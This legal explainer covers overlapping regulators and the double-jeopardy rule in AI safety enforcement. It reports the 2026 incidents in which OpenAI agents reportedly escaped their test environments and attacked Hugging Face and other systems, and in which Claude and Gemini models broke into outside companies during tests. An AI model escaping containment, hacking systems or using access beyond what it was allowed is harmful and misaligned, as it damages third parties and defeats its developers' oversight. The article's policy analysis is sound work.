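# Overlapping regulators and double jeopardy in enforcing AI safety obligations

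## What do overlapping enforcement and double jeopardy mean for AI?

Overlapping enforcement occurs when two or more public authorities have the power to act on the same conduct. AI companies often encounter it because one product can raise questions of safety, privacy, competition and consumer protection, and because they sell the same product in many countries at once. Double jeopardy, an older idea from criminal law, means trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The United States Constitution forbids it, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar ban. A company can face five regulators over the same conduct without facing double jeopardy, though people easily confuse the two ideas.

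AI safety obligations are legal duties on a company that builds or supplies AI to keep it from causing serious harm, or to be honest about the danger. One is the duty to assess and reduce serious risks, which the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude). Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), places a similar duty on very large online platforms, which must identify, analyse and mitigate the risks that stem from their services (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

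Some providers of "high-risk" AI systems, those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, must also report serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The AI Office then passes the information to a national authority, so two authorities learn of the same event.

A third duty is not to mislead the public about safeguards. Ordinary consumer protection law covers this in most places, so no AI law is needed. California's attorney general relied partly on this duty in suing OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents had hacked another company. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive.

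A single failure can breach all of these duties. Suppose a company skips a risk assessment, its model causes an accident, the company keeps quiet, and its website goes on promising rigorous testing. Several kinds of authority might then take an interest:

- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against general-purpose AI models and some AI systems.
- Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the AI Act against the remaining AI systems.
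- Data protection authorities, which every EU country has, enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.
- Competition authorities act against cartels and against dominant firms that abuse their position.
- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a federal agency that polices unfair or deceptive business practices and shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department.
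- State attorneys general are the chief legal officers of the US states and can sue companies in the state's name, often under its consumer protection law.

### Three kinds of overlap

Sometimes several authorities enforce the same rule. The EU's data protection authorities all enforce the GDPR, but they apply it to AI unevenly, which Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* attributes to differences in resources, technical expertise and national priorities. Italy's authority moved early. According to Slaughter and May's *To enforce or not*, it fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in April 2025.

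EU law limits this kind of overlap with the one-stop shop, a rule under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The social network X has its main establishment in Ireland, so the Irish authority is its lead authority. Gerke reports in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that in November 2026 this authority temporarily stopped X from training Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, on other people's personal data. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy opened its case, so the Italian authority could act alone.

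Several rules can also cover one act. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children, and Vergnolle puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X had duties under the DSA to assess and reduce such risks. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the GDPR applies too, and making or sharing images of child abuse is a crime. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned supplying AI systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards against it. In a recital (an explanatory clause) of the amending regulation, EU lawmakers acknowledged that the banned conduct may also be a crime and reminded member states of the rule against double punishment.

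A single act can also have effects in several territories. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, including teenagers. They filed in eight separate state courts, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported, after Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI could therefore face eight penalties and eight sets of court-ordered safeguards for the same design choices.

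Different kinds of overlap can occur in the same case. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's images also broke Canadian privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was still reporting on its own Grok investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026).

Different kinds of overlap need different remedies. When many authorities enforce one rule, lawmakers can appoint a lead authority, as the one-stop shop does. When many rules cover one act, lawmakers can tell the enforcers to coordinate or let one body apply more than one rule. But Iowa and British Columbia have no common lawmaker who could do either.

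### Enforcement gaps

An enforcement gap is the opposite failure, in which no authority acts on conduct that breaks a rule or that no rule covers. Adding authorities sometimes closes gaps, but a gap can remain even when several authorities could act, if none of them does.

X's risk reports show how the two can coexist. X has filed three annual reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. She reads the law as treating Grok as either part of X's own service or a system related to it, so X should have covered it in the reports. If she is right, X had a duty to cover Grok and an authority had the power to enforce that duty, but the images still spread.

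Overlapping regulators also have trouble sharing evidence. In *Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, pointed to recurring obstacles when authorities from different legal fields try to exchange information during investigations. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave one such obstacle in place. Under their recitals, authorities may use information from an AI Act case in a DSA case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, and a company under suspicion has little reason to agree.

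A rule may also exist before anyone is ready to enforce it. The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. A rule may also not quite cover the conduct in question. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into the agent break-ins of summer 2026, while legal experts question whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers accidents during tests.

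Companies can widen a gap by forum shopping, which means choosing the regulator or court they expect to be most favourable. US banks have long had a version of this called charter switching, in which a bank changes its main supervisor by changing its licence. An AI company that chooses the country of its main EU establishment also chooses its lead data protection authority, though it may pick the country for other reasons.

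### Double jeopardy, ne bis in idem and lesser complaints

Europe's rule against double jeopardy is called ne bis in idem, or "not twice for the same". Article 50 of the EU Charter forbids trying or punishing a person again in criminal proceedings for an offence on which a court in the Union has already finally acquitted or convicted them. Few AI cases are criminal in the ordinary sense. But Tielemans explains in *Sanctions under EU GDPR and recent data regulations* that EU courts also apply the principle to administrative penalties that are severe and meant to punish, and large regulatory fines probably qualify.

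A company that relies on the double jeopardy principle has to show that an earlier case ended in a final decision on the merits, one that nobody can appeal any longer, and that the new case concerns the same material facts. Those facts must be identical and linked in time, place and subject, but it doesn't matter how each authority classifies them legally. Even then, EU courts have often allowed a second case where the two laws have different but complementary aims.

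The protection against double jeopardy, ne bis in idem, is much narrower than the usual complaint about too many regulators. A company can complain about cost, delay and inconsistency as soon as a second regulator writes to it. Ne bis in idem can apply with just two authorities, but only after one has finished its case and the other then tries to punish the company for the same facts.

Article 50's protection also applies only within the Union, so a French decision can block a German one but not one by Ofcom. In the United States, the doctrine of dual sovereignty lets the federal government and a state each punish the same act, because each is enforcing its own law.

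The law distinguishes between three situations that a company might object to. The first is parallel investigations, which are generally lawful, even if burdensome. Tielemans, writing while the AI Act was still a proposal, saw them as the main weakness of the double jeopardy defence, because while two cases are both under way, neither is final and so neither blocks the other. The order in which the cases end may matter more than the order in which they began.

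Double jeopardy concerns duplicated penalties. The law can ban the second penalty outright or, more mildly, use crediting, in which the later authority reduces its penalty to reflect what the company has already paid for the same conduct. The amending regulation takes this second approach for the AI Act and the DSA. Under its recitals, the authorities should take account of earlier final fines so that the total stays proportionate.

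Regulators can also issue conflicting orders. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office may order a company to retain data the Office needs to check compliance, while a data protection authority may order the same company to erase personal data. If the two orders cover the same files, the company cannot obey both. Neither ne bis in idem nor crediting solves this problem, because neither order is a punishment. The Act contains a clause leaving data protection law unaffected, but Hajduk, who studied a 2023 draft with similar wording, doubted in *AI Act and GDPR* that such clauses settle much in practice. The authorities have to coordinate, or a court has to decide.

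### Insurance or duplication?

People who favour overlap see it as insurance against a single regulator that is short of staff, under political pressure, or captured, meaning that it has come to serve the industry it oversees. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) summarises a November 2025 letter in which 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to override state laws on AI risks. The suits against OpenAI lend the argument some support because officials of both parties brought them, whereas a single federal agency would have answered to one administration. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican attorneys general, and the California official who sued a month later is a Democrat.

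Critics respond that each extra enforcer has drawbacks. In Hodge (2023), legal experts warned that companies could face several fines for one offence if their AI misused personal data or harmed consumers. Hajduk worried about costs that arise before any fine. Because each authority can punish, a company has to follow every authority's reading of the law, and its costs rise where those readings differ. He allowed that these costs might be justified to protect fundamental rights. Another objection is fairness, since eight penalties for one product decision may add up to more than any single court would have thought deserved. This objection is weaker if each state punishes only the harm to its own residents, because then the penalties do not cover the same harm.

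The effect of overlap depends largely on whether the authorities act independently. Suppose three authorities each have a 30% chance of acting on a given breach (the numbers are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 66%, and the chance that two or more do is about 22%. Overlap then guards against one authority failing to act, and crediting can deal with most of the excess punishment. If instead all three respond to the same headlines, they all act 30% of the time and none acts the other 70%. Companies then face the costs of duplicate cases over well-publicized breaches, while other breaches lead to no enforcement.

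After Grok's images became notorious, authorities from the EU, Britain and Canada got involved, which looks more like the second pattern. But a few famous scandals cannot settle the matter, because breaches that no authority noticed leave hardly any record.

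## Which authorities are acting on the 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents?

Several authorities responded to the hacking incidents of summer 2026, as several had to the Grok images. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Euronext. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September.

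In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes OpenAI as facing a "many-pronged inquiry" into its privacy, safety and cybersecurity practices. The table lists the official actions by date, as of early December 2026. All of them concern OpenAI, and those of the AI Office and the FTC also concern Anthropic.

| Authority and date | Legal basis | Facts at issue | Penalty or order | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
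| 15 states led by Iowa, August | No claim filed | The attack on Hugging Face | None sought yet | Inquiry | Zweifel-Keegan |
| AI Office, October | AI Act duties to assess and reduce serious risks | The attack on Hugging Face; Claude models' entry into three organisations | Fine of up to 3% of yearly sales | Commission assessing the companies' replies; formal proceedings in preparation | Stanciuc |
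| FTC, 14 October | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | None sought yet | Investigation; demands for documents sent | Zweifel-Keegan |
| Eight states, 14 October | State consumer protection law, with other claims in some states | Harm to minors and misleading claims about safety; the incidents in part | Civil penalties, deletion of data, limits on testing | Separate suits filed in eight state courts | Zweifel-Keegan |
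| California, 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | The attack on Hugging Face, other escapes, and promises about safeguards | Civil penalties, surrender of profits, court-ordered changes | Suit filed | Boone |

None of these is a data protection or cybersecurity authority, though both kinds could have grounds to act. California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions an incident involving Australia's Medicare portal. If agents also reached Europeans' personal data, the GDPR could apply even if the AI Act did not.

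### The European Commission's requests

Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed the Commission privately before the public learned of the incidents. At that point the AI Office could not compel them to say more. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models had applied since 2025, but the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. If the Office fines OpenAI for the July attack, the company could object that nobody had the power to impose such a fine at the time, and the Office could answer that the duty was already in force.

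The Office began by writing to AI developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described a first round of letters, sent in or before early September, with questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

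On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Bot Mutiny reported that the experts warned that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

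Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. The latter matters because the Commission's claim to jurisdiction rests partly on effects in Europe.

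A request for information does not accuse a company of anything. The Commission is preparing formal proceedings, which would be more serious. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that they could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions.

The AI Office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees market restriction as one of the office's strongest tools but doubts that it would prevent the next incident. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can reply that it has fixed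 the problem, or that it has shut down the model and moved to another. His objection is particularly strong here because market restriction does not affect a model that was never on sale.

### The FTC and the state attorneys general

The Iowa-led coalition of fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, opened its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in August. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. On 14 October it reportedly sent the first two civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each was a request, more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

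The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is looking into whether the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their eight suits on the same day as the FTC's demands. The suits are mostly about ChatGPT's users, and the agent incidents are a minor part of them. The states allege that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while rushing its safety tests, let harm to minors spread, and failed to tell consumers what to expect. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that the attorneys general used the opportunity to include a variety of concerns in each suit.

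Arizona's complaint shows how the parts fit together. It makes five allegations against OpenAI:

1. It made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight.
2. It hid design features that encourage users to depend on the chatbot.
3. It designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
4. It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
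5. It failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

Only the fifth concerns the agents. Even there, Arizona treats the hacking as deception, so it would have to show that OpenAI misled consumers, not merely that its containment failed.

The claims in the other suits vary with each state's laws. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and relies on its own children's online privacy statute. Montana alleges breaches of its general privacy law, including the collection of minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa cites harm to older residents, which can raise the penalty under its law. Each state wants a local jury to hear its case.

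The states seek civil penalties, the deletion of data, and injunctions that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI until it has specific safeguards in place. A court could therefore restrict research in a case that is largely about teenagers and chatbots.

### California's complaint

Of these actions, only California's suit both makes a full set of public allegations and focuses mainly on the agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta had been investigating for months. He had already dealt with OpenAI in 2025, when he was one of the officials who cleared its corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

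The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI knew that its models could find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and deliberately removed or left out protections while training and experimenting with them. OpenAI then allegedly tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources. California also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

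Besides the Hugging Face attack, California describes attacks on code databases and public information websites, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is accurate, it weakens any defence that the July attack was a freak accident, but it does not show how serious the other losses of control were.

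California's complaint against OpenAI has two legal bases. The first is section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, including misleading the public. Here the state cites OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The second is public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large. California argues that unsafe experiments threaten anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up its profits from them, and pay civil penalties.

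OpenAI objects that California is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The objection has some merit. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, but California has sued only OpenAI over these events. California would presumably answer that its case depends on what OpenAI knew and promised, not just on its agents' escape.

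The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about one attack while withholding records of the others.

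The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI (the most advanced models). According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to have rules governing their internal use of frontier models. The attorney general enforces it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million.

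California may still be relying on SB 53. Section 17200 covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and under the "unlawful" branch a plaintiff can treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition without naming that statute in the caption. Some of the allegations would suit such a claim, especially the one that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The duty to report incidents fits less well, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state can also seek penalties directly under SB 53, so a single authority may have two ways to punish the same conduct.

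### Which cases rest on the same facts?

The AI Office's involvement, the Iowa-led inquiry, California's suit and Arizona's fifth allegation all relate to the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC's demands are broad enough to cover it. Most of the eight states' allegations do not relate to the attack. A penalty for giving teenagers dangerous advice would not punish OpenAI a second time for the attack, even if one trial led to penalties for both.

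California's unfair competition claim and Arizona's fifth allegation are the most similar, since both concern a gap between what OpenAI told people about its testing and what happened during it. They may still differ in whom OpenAI allegedly misled, and the doctrine of dual sovereignty affects how much that difference matters.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office would instead have to prove that the company failed to adequately assess and reduce the risks of its models. A developer that candidly disclosed weak safeguards could avoid a deception claim but still face one under the AI Act. The evidence would be much the same in both cases: records of the test environment, the warnings that staff saw, and what they did about them. Whether European and American penalties for that conduct may be added together is a separate question.

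The overlap is smaller for Anthropic. The AI Office and the FTC are both asking about its safeguards, but no authority in the table has sued it.

The orders could conflict even where the penalties do not, because eight state courts, a California court and the AI Office might all have a say in how OpenAI tests its models. A company can often adapt a consumer product to each state's rules, for instance by checking users' ages only in some states, but it can't easily do this with a research environment that serves the whole company. If one court required OpenAI to keep its test models off the internet and another allowed limited access under supervision, OpenAI would in practice have to follow the stricter order everywhere.

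Alongside the official cases, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### The AI Act's exemption for research and testing

In Europe, the problem may be a gap in regulation rather than an overlap. The July attack came out of an internal test of unreleased technology, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models already on the market to report serious incidents, which in his view leaves no clear channel for telling the AI Office about such an accident.

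Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes the same view of the Commission's wider powers. He told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. In his view, an escape cannot count as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market, and sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

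A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates globally, and said the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

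The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model was on the market or in service, not on where the damage occurred. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly because the developer meant the test to stay inside.

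The other argument looks stronger. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate serious risks, including loss of control, runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the breach is the poor risk assessment, and the escape is evidence of it. Bloomberg's sources similarly described the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The AI Office would not have to claim that a runaway agent had entered the market, but it would still have to explain how the duty covers a model that the company never releases.

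The two arguments are hard to reconcile because under one the Act's duties apply from the first day of training, while under the other there is no enforcement during tests. They are compatible if developers owe the duties throughout but the Office enforces them only after a test has affected the outside world. That would be an enforcement policy, though, and a court would still have to decide what the exemption covers.

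The Commission's handling of an earlier incident suggests that it takes a broad view of the AI Act's scope. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report that the Act required. If a report was required, the Act must cover at least some accidents in testing, which Küsters doubts.

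Whether the AI Act applies may depend on how OpenAI was using the models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's technical report attributes the broadest confirmed role in the attack to a research model used only internally. She argues that the Act can cover an unreleased model if the company uses it in its own work. A lab that has a model write its code is arguably using it, while a lab that only measures the model's abilities is still testing it. This distinction is hard to apply when a lab does both with the same model, and the Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. The question is bound to come up again, because labs increasingly use unreleased models to help develop the next ones.

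If the exemption does apply, the AI Office might still examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the AI Act's Code of Practice. Both companies have signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Pandit proposes checking them against those commitments, and suggests that regulators could require a developer to restrict its models' internet access until it has fixed a safety problem.

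Küsters wants the Commission to spell out how developers should report serious accidents that happen before release, whether through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He sees the gap as structural because labs run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before a model goes on sale. Aviation handles a similar problem by having independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

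## When does European law forbid a second penalty for the same facts?

None of the authorities looking into the 2026 agent incidents has fined anyone yet, so no European court has had to decide whether a second fine for them would be lawful. The rules come from cases about postage, sugar, diesel cars and gas bills. In those cases judges work through five questions:

1. Are both penalties criminal in nature, whatever national law calls them?
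2. Has one of the cases ended in a final decision on the merits?
3. Are both cases against the same person?
4. Do both concern the same material facts?
5. If so, is the duplication nonetheless justified?

Article 50 of the EU Charter protects a company only if it succeeds on all of the first four points. Even then, the company may face a second penalty, because Article 52(1) lets the law limit fundamental rights under certain conditions. The Court of Justice of the European Union answers national courts' questions about how to interpret these rules, and the national courts then apply the answers to the facts and decide the cases. A company can therefore get a favourable ruling from the Court of Justice and still lose its case, as Volkswagen did.

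### When a fine counts as criminal

Article 50 covers only criminal proceedings, but most of the bodies that might fine an AI company are administrative. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a separate court that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, faced a similar problem in *Engel and Others v the Netherlands* (1976). Dutch soldiers had challenged military punishments that national law treated as disciplinary. To stop states from avoiding the guarantees of a criminal trial by relabelling an offence, the court set three criteria for deciding whether a charge is criminal: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the penalty the person risks.

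EU law uses the same Engel criteria, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *bpost* (2022), and leaves the national court to apply them.

The Volkswagen case shows most clearly when a regulatory fine counts as criminal. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, had fined Volkswagen €5 million for unfair commercial practices. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the fine had a punitive purpose and judged its severity by the maximum the law allowed, according to its *The principle ne bis in idem applies to penalties* (2023). eucrim's *Art. 50 of the Charter Protects Volkswagen from Further Administrative Penalties* adds that a fine can be punitive even if it is also meant to deter, and that the case for treating the Italian fine as criminal was stronger because it rose with the gravity and length of the breach and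 could exceed the company's unfair gain.

If a €5 million ceiling is severe enough for a fine to count as criminal, the much higher ceilings in EU digital law should be too. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and the AI Act allows up to 3% for developers of general-purpose models. Kapural (2026) similarly describes competition law as mostly administrative but criminal in character because of its fines.

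Orders that do not involve money are harder to classify, but closing a business can count as punishment. Bulgarian law let the tax authorities fine a trader and also seal its premises for the same VAT breach, in separate proceedings that ended up before different courts. In 2023 the Court of Justice found this incompatible with Article 50 because nothing ensured that the authorities coordinated or that the combined punishment fitted the breach. According to VATupdate, the Court objected again in *Beach and bar management*, a later case about the same kind of scheme.

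Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2024), took a narrower view, reasoning that the power to order an end to an unfair practice protects consumers and is not criminal in substance, so a foreign penalty cannot cancel it. Galantini (2024) doubts this, partly because the Court of Justice had described the Italian fine as a compulsory addition to the ban, which suggests the two belong together. The AI Office's power to restrict a model's access to the European market lies between these examples. A court would probably ask whether the Office used it to remove a danger or to punish the developer for a past one.

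### Which decision is final

A final acquittal on the merits protects against a second proceeding just as a final conviction does. A company that wins against one regulator can therefore rely on that decision against the next, if the other conditions hold.

How a decision becomes final does not matter. Volkswagen's German fine became final because the company paid it and formally waived its right to challenge it. This is one reason a company might want to settle early. The principle can also protect a company that was not fined. Competition authorities run leniency programmes that spare a cartel member from a fine if it confesses, and the Court has held that ne bis in idem applies even if the authority can only declare that the company broke the law.

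### How "the same offence" changed

Until 2022 the test for whether two cases concerned the same offence depended on the field of law. In competition cases the Court of Justice required the facts, the offender and the legal interest, meaning whatever the law exists to protect, to be the same. It set out this test in *Aalborg Portland* (2004) and repeated it in *Toshiba* (2012). Two authorities applying different laws could nearly always point to different legal interests, so a company could seldom show that they were punishing it for the same offence.

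Outside competition law, two cases counted as the same if they involved the same facts and the same offender. In *Sergey Zolotukhin v Russia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights adopted a test based on the facts. This helped defendants but caused problems for the many governments that punish tax evasion or market abuse twice, through an administrative body and through the criminal courts.

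Both European courts then allowed some systems that combine administrative and criminal penalties, though in different ways. In *A and B v Norway* (2016), two taxpayers had received tax penalties and then prison sentences for the same undeclared income. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because the two sets of proceedings had a sufficiently close connection in substance and time. It treated them as parts of a single response, so neither taxpayer had been tried twice.

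In *Menci* (2018), Italy prosecuted a trader for unpaid VAT after the tax authority had already penalised him. The Court of Justice accepted that this duplicated proceedings for the same facts, then asked whether Article 52(1) of the EU Charter justified it. The practical results resemble those at the European Court of Human Rights, but under the Court of Justice's approach the state has to defend the second case as an exception to a right.

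That left competition law with a test of its own. Michal Bobek, an advocate general (an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court), wanted the legal interest criterion to be the single test for all fields. He argued for this in September 2021 in both of the pending competition cases, including in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2021), on the sugar producer Nordzucker. The judges agreed that the tests should be unified but rejected his choice of test, as Wahl (2022) explains in *CJEU Clarified Duplication of Punitive Administrative Proceedings in Competition Law*. On 22 March 2022 the Grand Chamber, a panel of fifteen judges for important cases, dropped the legal interest criterion from competition law and adopted the approach of *Menci* instead.

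Since then, every field of EU law has used the same test, which requires identical (not merely similar) facts that involve the same perpetrator and are "inextricably linked together in time and space". *Greater coherence for ne bis in idem* (Davio and Gambardella, 2022) calls the developments in *bpost* significant. They helped companies on the fourth question, but companies could lose much of that gain on the fifth, because the different aims of two laws now help to justify a second penalty.

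How an authority defines the breach also matters, because the more conduct it treats as one infringement, the more of that conduct a final decision is likely to cover. ISDC's *EU News Click Read 202* (2026) lists a judgment of 29 January 2026 on when several unfair trading practices make up a "single infringement" with a single fine. The case also raised ne bis in idem.

### bpost and the conditions for two fines

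bpost is Belgium's main postal company. Some of its customers send bulk mail themselves, while others are consolidators, firms that prepare mail for many senders and hand it over together. In 2010 bpost began to calculate its quantity discounts separately for each sender, so consolidators no longer earned a discount on their combined volume.

The Belgian postal regulator decided in July 2011 that bpost's discounts discriminated against consolidators and fined it €2.3 million. In December 2012 the competition authority fined bpost a further €37.4 million for abuse of a dominant position, after taking the earlier fine into account. It considered that the same discounts, between January 2010 and July 2011, drove out consolidators and potential competitors and tied large customers to bpost.

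bpost then won the postal case. In March 2016 the Brussels Court of Appeal annulled the €2.3 million fine because the discounts did not discriminate, and that judgment became final. The company argued that this acquittal also ruled out the competition fine. The Brussels court agreed in November 2016, Belgium's Court of Cassation overturned its judgment two years later, and the Brussels court, now hearing the case again, asked Luxembourg for guidance.

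The Court of Justice told it to compare the facts in the two cases, including the periods they covered. If the facts were identical, the competition case limited bpost's right under Article 50, and the fine could stand only if the duplication met several conditions:

- **A basis in law.** Legislation must provide for both authorities' involvement. It must not let them pursue the same offence, or the same objective, twice.
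- **Complementary aims.** The two cases must address different aspects of the same harmful conduct. Postal rules were meant to open up the market for postal services, and competition law to keep competition in it undistorted. The Court accepted these as distinct and legitimate aims.
- **Foreseeability.** Clear and precise rules must let a company predict which conduct could lead to two cases, and that the authorities will coordinate.
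- **Coordination.** The authorities must actually have coordinated. A Belgian law provided for cooperation and the exchange of information, which the Court considered a suitable framework, but the Brussels court had to check whether the authorities had used it.
- **Closeness in time.** The Court saw no problem in a gap of almost seventeen months between the two fines, given how complex competition investigations are and that the authorities seemed to have worked partly in parallel.
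- **Overall proportionality.** The later authority must take the earlier penalty into account, and the total must match the seriousness of the breach. A second fine can be larger than the first without being excessive.

The European test for a second penalty therefore includes whether the authority took into account any earlier fine for the same facts. An authority that ignores one risks having its own fine overturned. Coordination between the authorities is the more demanding condition, because a court cannot make up for a lack of it years later by reducing the fine.

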